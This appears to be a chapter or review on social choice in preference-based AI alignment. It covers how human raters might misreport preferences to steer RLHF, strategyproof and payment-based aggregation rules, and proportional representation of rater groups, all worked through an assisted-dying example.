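We have assumed so far that raters answer honestly, but raters who know how a developer combines their answers can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. In the running example, 60% of raters (group 1) rank A (yes, with reasons) over B (both sides, no verdict) over C (a refusal), while 40% (group 2) rank B over C over A. Standard reward training ranks responses by Borda score, so B wins. Group 1 can make A win by claiming to prefer C to B.

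| Response | Score if everyone is honest | Score if group 1 lies | Score if both groups lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Raters in group 1 can misreport by picking the refusal whenever it appears beside B, without having to write out a false ranking. They don't all have to take part, because A wins once a little over 20% of all raters misreport this way.

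Group 2 can respond by misreporting too. If its members also claim to prefer C to B, C wins, which they prefer to A. The developer's data now shows every rater preferring C to B, the reverse of what they all actually prefer. The model learns to refuse, although no rater ranks a refusal first.

When ratings are averaged, a rater can gain by exaggerating. Suppose five people rate a criterion on a scale from −10 to 10, as in CoVal. Four give it 2 and the fifth gives it −4, so the mean is 0.8 and meeting the criterion raises a response's reward. If the fifth person says −10 instead, the mean falls to −0.4 and meeting the criterion lowers the reward. The median, which is the middle rating, is 2 in both cases.

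A person whose rating is below the median can't lower the median by rating lower, and rating above it could only raise it. So if people want the result to be as close as possible to their own rating, they can never do better than to rate honestly. But the median ignores how strongly people feel. If three people rate a criterion 1 and two rate it −10, the median is 1, although the mean is −3.4.

### Can a better voting rule prevent lying?

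With majority labels, group 1 would not need to lie, because A would win anyway, but raters can still gain from other lies. In the earlier cycle, 40% of raters rank A over B over C, 35% rank B over C over A, and 25% rank C over A over B. If the rule picks A, the 35% who rank A last can claim to rank C first, and C then beats both A and B by 60-40. Any rule that always picks a Condorcet winner must now pick C, which the 35% prefer to A. If the rule picks B or C instead, the group that ranks that response last can gain in the same way.

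A maximal lottery has this weakness too. In the cycle, it picks A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. If the 35% of raters value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0, they average 0.35 when they report honestly. They get 0.5 when they lie, because C is then certain to be chosen.

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved how restrictive this requirement is for rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance, and under which at least three alternatives can win. If such a rule accepts every possible ranking and is strategyproof, it always picks the favourite of one fixed rater.

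In 1977, Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. Such a rule can be strategyproof only if it is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either responds to a single voter or only ever chooses between two fixed alternatives. If the rule must also pick any alternative that everyone ranks first, it has to be a random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and follows that voter's preference. In the assisted dying example, it picks A 60% of the time and B 40%. Raters have no reason to lie, because their answers matter only if they are drawn, and the rule then follows the preference they reported.

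Raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their values even when their judgments are combined into a full ranking of responses, as in a reward model, rather than a single winner. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) assumes that voters want the collective ranking to match their own on as many pairs as possible. Even then, with at least five alternatives and an even number of voters, no strategyproof rule both treats voters alike and respects unanimous preferences. With four alternatives, the same holds when the number of voters is a multiple of four. A computer search established the smallest cases, and a separate program verified the whole theorem.

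Lederer also divides the number of pairs that match a voter's ranking after the best lie by the number that match when the voter is honest. For Borda and similar scoring rules, this ratio has no upper limit. This result is less serious than it sounds, because the ratio is infinite whenever honesty produces no matching pairs and the best lie produces even one.

Group 1's lie gains nothing by this measure, because the honest result (B over A over C) and the result of the lie (A over C over B) each match its true ranking on two of the three pairs. But a policy trained to maximise reward mostly gives the top response, so group 1 has good reason to care more about which response comes first than about the number of matching pairs.

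### How much damage can one liar do?

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who label comparisons to steer the final policy. Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across raters.

In a version of their simplest example, one rater cares only about detail and another only about tact. Response X scores 0.5 on both, while response Y scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on tact. If both raters report honestly, their scores add up to 1 for X and 0.75 for Y, so X wins and the first rater gets 0.5. If the first rater pretends to dislike tact as much as they like detail, the totals become 0.5 for X and 0.75 for Y, so Y wins and the first rater gets 0.75. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to help whoever is worst off,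 because the liar can pretend that X is worth nothing to them.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that a single lying rater can eliminate almost all of the available welfare. Suppose nine raters each give detail a weight of 1, and the method accepts weights of up to 9. Response X is detailed. Response Y has no detail, many bullet points, which no rater values, and a trace of humour, which only a tenth rater values. If the tenth rater reports a weight of 9 for bullet points, Y's reported total can slightly exceed X's. The policy then produces Y, which is worth nothing to nine raters and almost nothing to the tenth.

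The lie works only because the rater can report a preference nine times as strong as anyone else's. A developer could prevent this by rescaling every rater's weights to the same overall size, but that would also erase real differences in how much people care. In comparison data, a rater who would honestly pick a response 73% of the time can easily exaggerate by picking it every time.

Guaranteeing honesty can do just as much harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues used Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem to prove that, with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare, even with unlimited data. Suppose each of 100 raters has a favourite response worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and they all value a compromise response at nearly 1. The compromise is worth almost 100 in total, while any rater's favourite is worth about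 1. If a single rater decides, they will pick their favourite, even if that rater is drawn at random. Rules that choose between two fixed responses don't help either, because with enough possible compromises they will nearly always miss the one that raters want.

### The pessimistic median

A developer can do better than this bound by making assumptions about which policies are possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of weights that makes a rater's recorded choices most probable. It has five steps:

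1. Fit a separate reward to each rater's comparisons, with one weight per feature.
2. Find the range of weights that is plausible for each rater given the data.
3. Take the median weight across raters for each feature. Because each rater's weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
4. Score every policy by its value under the least favourable medians in that range.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

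The method assumes that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently, for example by adding detail without losing tact. If the developer also knew everyone's weights exactly, the best policy would raise a feature as far as possible when its median weight is positive and lower it as far as possible when the median is negative. With an odd number of raters, the median is positive exactly when most raters' weights are positive, so the method is in effect a majority vote on each feature. Raters who want more detail can't do better than to report a positive weight for it, and exaggerating that weight gains them nothing because only the sign of the median matters.

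With limited data, estimation errors can flip a sign, so honesty is only approximately the best choice. If each rater labels $n$ comparisons and there are $d$ features, rater $i$ can gain at most about

$$\kappa_i \sqrt{d/n}$$

by lying, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly the rater's comparisons cover the possible policies. Most guarantees for RLHF need good data only about the best policy. This one needs good data about every policy, because a lie could lead to any of them.

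The welfare lost compared with the best policy is at most about $\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$, again leaving out constants and with a factor for data coverage in the second term. The second term grows with the number of raters, so if the developer doubles that number, each rater must label four times as many comparisons to keep the term the same. The factor of $k$ remains even if all raters have identical preferences. These requirements are far beyond ordinary datasets. With 768 features, each rater must label 76,800 comparisons to bring $\sqrt{d/n}$ down to 0.1.

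The first term, $\sqrt{d/k}$, is supposed to shrink as more raters join, because the median approaches the mean. The proof assumes that raters' weights come independently from a distribution in which extreme values are rare, but this doesn't ensure that the median approaches the mean. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −2. The mean is −0.2, so average welfare is highest when the feature is low. The median stays close to 1 however many raters join, so the method raises the feature. The guarantee requires the median and the mean to coincide, as they do when opinions are spread evenly around the average. It fails when a mild majority faces a strongly opposed minority, a common pattern in moral disagreement.

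Independent features are also a strong assumption for text, as the conflict between stating an answer and not steering the reader shows.

### Voting on one pair at a time

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* leaves aside the problem of estimating preferences and asks which ways of combining them are strategyproof. At each step, the deployed model receives a prompt with two possible responses and picks one. Let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in query $z$. A model with parameters $\theta$ picks the first response with probability $\sigma(\langle\theta,\alpha_z\rangle)$. Its impact is the vector

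$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\langle\theta,\alpha_z\rangle) - \tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

If $\theta_n$ is the vector of weights person $n$ gives to the features, then $\langle\theta_n,\psi\rangle$ is how much better off that person is than if the model flipped a coin for every query. Two models with the same impact $\psi$ are therefore equally good for everyone, even if the models' parameters are very different.

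In the assisted dying example, suppose each response counts as its own feature and the model sees the three possible pairs equally often. A model that chose by coin flip would give each response a third of the time. A model that follows the probabilities from the standard fit gives A 40% of the time, B 47% and C 13%, so its impact vector is about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C. As before, let group 1 value A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0. The group's gain over coin flips is then 1 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.13, or about 0.08.

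*Algorithmic Impact* proves that a rule is strategyproof if and only if it works like a menu. The other people's reports determine which impacts are available to a person, and the rule gives that person the one they like best. Choosing the Borda winner fails this test because, when group 2 reports honestly, A is available to group 1, but group 1 gets it only by lying.

Voting separately on each query passes the test. Each person votes for one of the two responses, and the rule can be a majority vote, a weighted lottery, or anything else in which extra votes for a response never make it less likely to be chosen. A person's welfare is assumed to be a sum over queries, and a vote on one pair affects only that pair, so an honest vote is always best. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, because the assumption rules out many preferences that the theorem allows.

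The result assumes that a person's welfare is a sum over queries. This would fail for anyone who objects to a model that supports assisted dying in one answer and opposes it in another, even if they could accept either answer alone. The result also requires each pair to be a separate decision. If the winner of A against B then faces C, a vote on the first pair affects which pair comes next, and raters can again gain by lying.

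### What does a random dictatorship cost?

A random dictatorship is one way of voting query by query. The expected impact is the same whether the developer draws one person and follows their preferences on every query or draws a new person for each query. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that the developer doesn't need a separate model for each person, because a single model that picks responses with the right probabilities can match this impact or come as close to it as the developer wants.

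In the worst case, a random dictatorship achieves almost none of the possible welfare gain over coin flips. This can happen when a small group has a very strong preference and almost everyone else has a weak preference the other way. The draw usually selects someone from the majority, and the small group loses far more than the others gain.

To measure the loss in practice, the paper estimated each person's preferences from choices they had made in four earlier studies. It then calculated the share of the best achievable gain over coin flips that a random dictatorship would lose. The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people on each side of a query, averaged over queries.

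| Type of choice | Share of the gain lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Which language model response is better | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Where donated food should go | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom to save in a trolley problem | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The paper explains the limited losses partly by noting that people in the kidney and food studies mostly agreed on which features were good and differed on how much each mattered. But the loss is larger for food than for language model responses, where people often disagreed on which features were good. People who agree on this can still make different choices. For example, two people may both want food to go to poor neighbourhoods and to nearby ones, but choose differently when the poorer neighbourhood is further away. The majority margin fits the results better than agreement about features does.

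The trolley figure is the least reliable. The fitted preferences predicted only 60% of the choices left out of the fit, and the predicted probabilities were less accurate than always predicting 50-50. Some of the apparent disagreement is probably estimation error, which would make the loss look larger than it is.

These percentages also depend on using coin flips as the baseline. In the assisted dying example, suppose group 2 values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. A random dictatorship that decides pair by pair then loses 54% of the best achievable gain over coin flips, but only 13% of the best achievable average utility. All the figures assume honest reports. To decide whether a random dictatorship is worth the loss of welfare, a developer would also need to know how much welfare other rules lose when people misreport their values, which the study didn't measure.

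### When does RLHF behave like a random dictatorship?

Standard RLHF pools everyone's labels, and *Algorithmic Impact* proves that the result can have the same expected impact as a random dictatorship, in which the developer draws a rater for each pair of responses and follows that rater's choice. The first-order condition behind the Borda ranking makes the fitted model's average prediction for each response correct, even when its predictions for individual pairs are wrong. If the deployed model picks between two responses with the fitted model's predicted probabilities, each response therefore appears exactly as often as it would under the random dictatorship.

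The match holds only if training and deployment have the same mix of queries, raters always choose the response they prefer, and each rater's chance of being drawn is the same for every query. The policy must also sample from the fitted probabilities. If it always gives the response with the highest reward instead, it picks the Borda winner, and group 1 again gains from its lie.

An ordinary RLHF policy lies between these cases, and a smaller penalty strength $\beta$ brings it closer to always giving the highest-reward response. The table shows group 1's average utility, assuming the reference model gives A, B and C equally often.

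| How the policy uses the fitted rewards | Group 1 is honest | Group 1 lies |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses within random pairs, using the fitted probabilities | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| RLHF with $\beta = 1$ | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| Always gives the highest-reward response | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Lying leaves group 1 slightly worse off when the policy chooses within pairs. With ordinary RLHF, group 1 gains slightly from lying at $\beta = 1$ and far more when the penalty is weaker. Protection against lying therefore depends on how the developer uses the reward as well as how they fit it.

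Even when the policy chooses within pairs, raters can gain by misreporting if their honest answers would be inconsistent. Always picking the response they usually prefer makes the model give it more often. *Algorithmic Impact* shows that a rater can always gain by exaggerating a little more. If everyone exaggerates as far as possible, each person always votes for the response they prefer, and the result approaches a random dictatorship. Nobody misreports which response they prefer, but the developer loses the information about strength of preference that inconsistent answers carry.

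### Could developers charge for influence?

Economists often deal with misreporting by charging people for the effect of their reports on others. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to groups that share the cost of a model, such as hospitals with different specialisms. Each group reports its size and a reward for every response, and the developer trains a model to maximise the total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without charges, groups can usually gain by misreporting. For example, a group can often make its preferred responses more likely by understating the value of the one it likes least.

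The remedy is based on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists. Let $b_j(y)$ be the value that group $j$ reports for response $y$, and let $y^*$ be the winner. Ignoring the penalty, group $i$ pays

$$c_i = \max_y \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(y) - \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(y^*),$$

which is how much better off the others would be if the developer ignored group $i$.

In the assisted dying example, group 1's total value is 0.6 for A and 0.06 for B, while group 2's is 0 for A and 0.4 for B. A wins if both groups report honestly. If group 2 exaggerates enough to make B win, it gains 0.4 but has to pay the 0.54 that group 1 loses, so lying leaves it 0.14 worse off.

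Park and colleagues propose similar charges for individual raters. In their example, raters report how likely the model should be to give each of two answers. The developer takes the lowest probability that anyone reports for each answer, then rescales the two so they add up to 100%. One rater wants the first answer 60% of the time, and everyone else wants it 20% of the time. If everyone reports honestly, the model gives the first answer 33% of the time. If the lone rater claims to want it 87% of the time, the model gives it the 60% of the time that rater actually wants, however many others there are. To discourage this, Park and colleagues suggest that a government could tax raters or that companies could adjust raters' pay.

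Kleine Buening and colleagues call payments "often impractical", and there are deeper objections to using them for moral judgments. The scheme assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to everyone. If it isn't, a rich person can afford to press a conviction that a poor person has to give up. Some people would also refuse to put a price on their view of assisted dying, and the mechanism cannot record that refusal. Even honest raters may have to pay. In the example, Group 1 owes 0.4 just because its sincere view prevails. Charging is easier to defend when hospitals are dividing the cost of a shared service than when people are making moral judgments.

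### Do raters lie on purpose?

None of these papers reports a rater lying to steer a language model. Kleine Buening and colleagues say only that labellers might do so, and Sun and colleagues simulate misreports with reward models instead of observing people. Park and colleagues compare such misreporting to online ratings, where users may give extreme scores to move an average.

Contractors who label responses for pay have little obvious reason to lie. They may not know how the developer combines their labels, and they may not care what the model says about a given subject. Members of the public who volunteer to judge political or moral questions are more likely to care. A single person has little influence over a large dataset, but an organised campaign could have much more, as group 1's lie shows. (Some proportional rules limit what a coordinated group can gain.)

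The lack of reported cases of misreporting is weak evidence that raters are honest, because consistent lies look the same as sincere opinions. Filtering out inconsistent raters would even favour people who exaggerate their views by always giving the same answer.

Developers can still measure how much a rater could gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists strategic manipulation as unsolved but describes a method from auction research. A program searches for the misreport that would benefit a participant most, and that gain, called regret, shows how vulnerable the rule is. A developer could do the same with a reward model by changing some raters' labels, retraining and checking whether the new policy suits those raters better. The review warns that a weak search can miss the most effective lies and make a rule look safer than it is.

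## Should each group get a proportional say?

When raters split 51-49 between two responses, standard RLHF and Nash learning always give the majority's response unless a penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. If two in every hundred raters change their minds, the policy switches completely to the other response. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* uses a near-tie like this to argue that a policy should reflect how many people hold each view.

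A developer could divide influence among groups in at least three ways. One is to vary the answers to a single prompt so that each group's favourite appears in proportion to the group's size. Another is to give one answer per prompt but let each group decide the answer for a fair share of the prompts. A third is to choose a small set of principles or reward models that together represent everyone.

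### What a group can claim

Most of the theory comes from committee elections, in which $n$ voters each approve some of the candidates and a rule fills $k$ seats. Dong and Peters (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, start from the case that everyone accepts, in which each voter supports exactly one party. A party with 31% of the voters should then get at least three of ten seats. But raters don't belong to parties, so a general definition has to be based on groups identified from the ballots.

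Justified representation does this with a quota of $n/k$ voters. If a group of at least that size approves a common candidate, at least one of its members must approve someone on the committee.

Suppose 100 people choose four principles for a model to follow. Of these people, 51 approve of principles 1 to 4, and the other 49 approve of principles 5 to 8. Picking the four most popular principles gives the 49 none that they approve of. The quota is 25 people (100/4), so justified representation requires at least one principle from their list.

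Two stronger axioms guarantee larger groups more representation. Both apply to any group with at least $\ell$ quotas of voters who all approve the same $\ell$ candidates. Proportional justified representation (PJR) requires the committee to include at least $\ell$ candidates whom somebody in the group approves. Extended justified representation (EJR) requires at least one member of the group to approve at least $\ell$ of the winners. The 51 people have just over two quotas, so both axioms guarantee them two principles. The axioms guarantee the 49 one principle, and the fourth place can go to either group.

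A committee that satisfies EJR always exists, and efficient methods can find one. A more demanding condition, the core, requires that no group with $\ell$ quotas can name $\ell$ candidates that every member prefers to the committee. Dong and Peters reported in May 2026 that nobody knew whether a committee meeting this condition always exists.

### Mixing the answers to one prompt

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* applies proportionality to the policy's probabilities. Let $w_k$ be the share of raters whose first choice is response $y_k$, and let $\pi(y_k)$ be the chance that the policy gives that response. Population-proportional alignment requires

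$$\pi(y_k) \ge \alpha\, w_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where $\alpha$ is above 0 and at most 1, and may depend on the profile. With $\alpha = 1$ the policy matches the population exactly, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ each group gets at least half its share.

A second axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can gain by lying. No matter how its members misreport, their favourite's probability can't exceed $\gamma_1 w_k + \gamma_2$, where $\gamma_1$ is positive and the two constants add up to 1. A group can therefore make its favourite certain only if it contains everyone.

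A random dictatorship satisfies both axioms perfectly, but the developer needs to know raters' first choices. Anonymous comparisons don't reveal them, as two populations show:

| Population | A over B | A over C | B over C | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each rank A-B-C, B-A-C and C-A-B | 67% | 67% | 67% | A 33%, B 33%, C 33% |
| Two thirds rank A-B-C, one third rank C-B-A | 67% | 67% | 67% | A 67%, B 0%, C 33% |

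The comparisons do set an upper limit on each share. Raters whose favourite is A choose it in every comparison, so they can't outnumber the raters who choose A in its worst one. If $u_k$ is the lowest share of votes that $y_k$ gets against any other response, then $w_k \le u_k$. The proposed policy makes each response's probability proportional to its limit:

$$\pi(y_k) = \frac{u_k}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

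For the two populations in the table, the limits are 67%, 33% and 33%, so the policy gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each. Every group then gets at least 75% of its share, whichever population is real. In general the guarantee is $1/\sum_j u_j$, which a developer can calculate without knowing the groups. The drawback is that B appears a quarter of the time even if nobody ranks it first.

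The method does better on the assisted dying examples. In the original two-group example, 60% of raters rank A (a yes) over B (both sides) over C (a refusal), and 40% rank B over C over A. The limits for A, B and C are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, exactly matching the groups' sizes. It also matches the three groups in the earlier cycle (40%, 35% and 25%), which the maximal lottery did not.

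No method that relies on such comparisons can guarantee more than $\alpha = 2/M$ when there are $M$ responses. Suppose there are ten responses and every comparison splits evenly. The data don't favour any response, so a cautious policy gives each one 10% of the time. But half the raters might share a favourite that the other half rank last. The raters who share that favourite would get it only 10% of the time, a fifth of their 50% share.

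A group gains little by lying under this method. A group with 40% of the raters can never raise its favourite's probability above 70%, and that maximum is usually lower. Group 1's false claim to prefer C to B made A win under standard training, but here it raises C's limit from 0 to 0.4 and cuts A's probability from 60% to 43%.

Paraphrases are a more serious problem for language models. Suppose the data include two rewordings of B that raters like exactly as much as B. Each version gets 40% of the votes against A and 50% against the other versions, so each has a limit of 0.4. The limits now add up to 1.8, and A's probability drops from 60% to 33%, although no rater's preferences have changed. This happens because the method limits each response separately, even though the same 40% of raters support all three versions of B. A developer would have to group responses by meaning before applying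 the method.

### Proportionality against the majority's favourite

No rule can satisfy population-proportional alignment and also always choose the Condorcet winner, because in a 51-49 split the Condorcet winner would get everything. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* therefore adds a setting that moves between the two aims. With sharpness $s$ (the paper's $\beta$, unrelated to the RLHF penalty), the policy becomes

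$$\pi(y_k) \propto u_k\, e^{s u_k}.$$

At $s = 0$ this is the original method. As $s$ grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest limit, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. At $s = 10$, the policy gives the majority's response 92% of the time under a 60-40 split but only 56% under a 51-49 split, so a small shift in opinion no longer reverses the policy.

The tests used a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, and film rankings from 1,297 people. For the language model, the baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

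| Test | Method | Win rate | Lowest fraction of a group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 films | RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| 20 films | Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| 20 films | Proportional, $s = 0$ | 60% | 0.49 |
| 10 colours | DPO | 86% | 0.00 |
| 10 colours | Proportional, $s = 0$ | 62% | 0.09 |
| Style of answer | DPO | 85% | 0.38 |
| Style of answer | Proportional, $s = 0$ | 84% | 0.50 |

The win rate is how often raters would prefer the policy's choice to a random film or to the untrained model's answer. On films, proportionality lowers the win rate by 18 percentage points. But every group gets about half its share or more, and a group that lies gains much less. The average gain in probability from lying was 0.061 under RLHF and 0.012 under Nash learning, but below 0.001 for the proportional method at $s = 1$.

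The language model results are weaker. On colours, the worst-served group got 9% of its share, but a model that named the ten colours at random would guarantee every group at least 10%. The improvement in style is clearer, although GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, both supplied the preferences and sorted the answers into groups. None of these tests involved a moral question.

### Sharing out wins across prompts

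The other approach gives one answer to each prompt but aims to be fair across many prompts. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that if 51% of voters always agree, majority rule gives them every decision. Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026), in *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences*, describe a similar problem in RLHF, in which half the raters always rank the most concise response first, a third prefer the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious. If the developer trains on the response with the most first places, every training target is concise. Over twelve prompts, a proportional rule would pick six concise responses, four detailed ones and two cautious ones.

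The axioms for proportional representation on elected committees can also be applied to raters, with prompts in place of seats. Under these axioms, if a quarter of the raters agree with each other on all twelve prompts, their preferred response should win on at least three. If they agree on only eight of the prompts, it should win on at least two.

Whether a group gets its proportional share depends on how its wins are counted. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, four voters make eight decisions. Voters 1 and 2 both approve option a every time, but voter 1 also approves b and voter 2 also approves c. Because they are half the electorate, they are owed four wins. PJR allows the rule to choose b twice and c twice, so each of them approves only two of the outcomes. EJR rules this out by requiring that at least one of them approve at least four.

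The Method of Equal Shares, one of the rules Chandak and colleagues study, gives every voter the same budget of imaginary money. Each decision has a price, its supporters split the cost, and the option that costs each supporter least wins. Suppose 100 raters have one coin each and split 51 to 49 on each of 100 prompts, and each prompt costs one coin. The 51 raters each pay 1/51 of a coin per prompt and win the first 51 prompts, which uses up their money. The other 49 win the rest. Sequential Phragmén, a rule based on nineteenth-century work by Lars Edvard Phragmén, pays voters gradually instead, so the two groups take turns. Under either rule, which group decides a prompt depends on when it arrives, and that timing has no moral significance.

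Chandak and colleagues tried such rules on data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save. They trained a model of each country's judgments and applied the rules to the models' votes on new cases. When the countries' models disagreed enough for the rule to matter, proportional voting spread satisfaction more evenly than a single model trained on answers from every country.

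If raters rank options instead of approving them, a developer must also decide how far down a ranking a rater would still be content. Hazon and colleagues require choices to be proportional wherever this cutoff falls. If the cutoff is the same for all raters but can vary between prompts, a rule that is given the number of prompts in advance can guarantee PJR to groups that agree on every prompt. If each rater can have a different cutoff on each prompt, no rule can guarantee even justified representation, but having raters take turns choosing comes as close to PJR as any rule can.

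These rules suit a developer choosing target responses for a fixed training set. After deployment, the number of prompts isn't known in advance, and the model normally has no record of whose preferences it followed in earlier conversations, so the developer would have to build the sharing into the reward.

### Can one fixed score be proportional?

Suppose each group scores responses by a weighted sum of features, and the developer needs one set of weights for everyone. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed that if the developer averages the groups' weights, a minority wins less than its share of the disputed cases, and the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. If groups misreport their weights strategically, there may be no stable outcome in pure strategies, and where there is one, the majority wins every dispute.

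Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, average directions instead. Treat each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. The angular mean is the arrow that minimises the average squared angle to all the groups' arrows, with larger groups counting for more. If pairs of responses differ equally often in every direction, two arrows at an angle $\phi$ (in degrees) agree on a fraction $1 - \phi/180$ of pairs. For a minority with 40% of raters, the two methods give these results:

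| Angle between the two groups | Disputes the minority wins, averaged weights | Disputes the minority wins, angular mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 37% | 40% |
| 150° | 26% | 40% |
| 180° | 0% | 40% |

Baharav and colleagues proved that, under this assumption about the pairs, the angular mean agrees with each group on at least its share of comparisons in the long run. No fixed set of weights can guarantee this in every batch of responses, but the shortfall shrinks as batches grow.

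In the last row of the table, two groups want exactly opposite things. The angular mean lies 72° from the majority's arrow, so it has to point towards something neither group cares about. If the groups disagree only about how far a response should support assisted dying, the score puts about three times as much weight on an irrelevant feature, such as sentence length, as on that question. This is in effect as arbitrary as drawing lots, except that the model will score the same response the same way each time. Neither group gets a reason it could accept for the score.

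Opposition this extreme may be rare. In data on self-driving cars, kidney allocation and food donations, Baharav and colleagues found that people's weights were similar enough for every rule to perform almost equally well. The rules' results differed noticeably only when the researchers kept just the two features that divided people most. In the kidney data, averaging the weights then gave the worst-served person 0.3 times their share of agreement, while the angular mean gave 3.3 times. But each of the 404 people counted as a separate group, so a full share meant agreeing with that person on one comparison in 404. A large minority whose members have slightly different weights gets no stronger guarantee than a single person does.

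### Compressing many rankings into a few

Instead of forcing everyone into one score, a developer could keep several reward models. One for every person would cost too much, so Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, ask how to replace $n$ rankings with $k$ rankings that represent them fairly. They call it ranking compression and define three axioms. For any whole number $t$ up to $k$, each one protects patterns that appear in at least $t \cdot n/k$ of the original rankings:

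- Positional proportionality: if that many rankings place a response in their top $\ell$, at least $t$ of the new rankings must do so too.
- Pairwise proportionality: if that many rankings place one response above another, at least $t$ of the new rankings must agree.
- Proportionality for solid coalitions: if that many rankings put the same set of responses ahead of all others, in any order, at least $t$ of the new rankings must also put that set on top.

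In one example, two raters rank A over B over C, one ranks B over C over A, and one ranks C over A over B. The developer wants two rankings, so any pattern that two of the four raters share must appear in at least one of those rankings.

| The two new rankings | Positional | Pairwise | Solid coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-C-B and C-B-A | Yes | No | No |
| B-A-C and C-A-B | No | Yes | No |
| A-B-C and B-A-C | No | No | Yes |
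| A-B-C and C-A-B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three rows, which come from the paper, show that none of the axioms implies another. The last row shows that all the axioms can hold at once.

Halpern and colleagues proved that positional proportionality and proportionality for solid coalitions can each always be achieved. Pairwise proportionality cannot always be achieved when there are at least two new rankings and at least two more original rankings than new ones. Their simplest counterexample has 24 responses. For four raters and two new rankings, a computer search found no failure with up to seven responses, so failures may be uncommon in small cases.

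All three axioms can hold at once if the original rankings fit Duncan Black's pattern of preferences along a line (single-peaked preferences) and the developer is free to write new rankings. The rankings of the original two groups in the assisted dying example fit this pattern. If the $k$ rankings must come from actual raters, in some cases none of the three axioms can be satisfied.

Which groups get a guarantee also depends on the number of rankings. With five, the 60% group is guaranteed three and the 40% group two. With two, a group needs half the raters to be guaranteed any, so both rankings could come from the larger group. *Allocation Proportionality of OWA-Based Committee Scoring Rules* (2026) also warns that a solid coalition can lose its guarantee if its members' top choices differ slightly.

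Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that raters often supply only a few comparisons rather than full rankings, and that someone still has to turn each new ranking into a reward function. The developer must also decide what happens when the resulting models disagree.

### Should a moral answer depend on a draw?

If 10% of raters want a chatbot to help people secretly track a former partner, then under exact proportionality it would help with one in ten such requests. That is clearly wrong, because the danger to the person being tracked doesn't depend on how many raters approve. Similarly, if 10% of raters hold a false belief about a vaccine, a proportional policy would repeat it to one user in ten.

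The usual reply is that only some answers should be up for a vote. *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) allows for this by defining what each group is owed when only certain combinations of choices are permitted. A group can claim a number of choices only if that leaves everyone else enough room for theirs. But the theory takes the limits as given, so a majority could use them to exclude a view it dislikes. A limit therefore needs a reason that would hold however many people supported the view, such as serious harm to someone else or a plain factual error. No such reason seems to rule out any of the three responses about assisted dying.

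Even when both answers are permissible, mixing them satisfies fewer users overall if users have the same views as raters. Always giving A satisfies 60% of them, while a 60-40 mix satisfies $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52%. Group 2's members go from never getting the answer they want to getting it 40% of the time, while group 1's members go from always getting it to getting it 60% of the time. The mix helps the minority, but it picks answers at random instead of giving each user the one they prefer.

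Drawing lots is also harder to justify here than for Peter Diamond's two patients, who can't both have a single dose of a drug. A chatbot can give different users different answers, or cover several views in one answer. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims that people often confuse: presenting the range of views that people support (Overton pluralism), following a perspective that someone specifies (steerable pluralism), and matching how common each answer is (distributional pluralism). The first two avoid the lottery, but the dispute remains. Response B presents the range of views, and 60% of raters would rather have a verdict. Following each user's perspective could mean telling people what they already believe.

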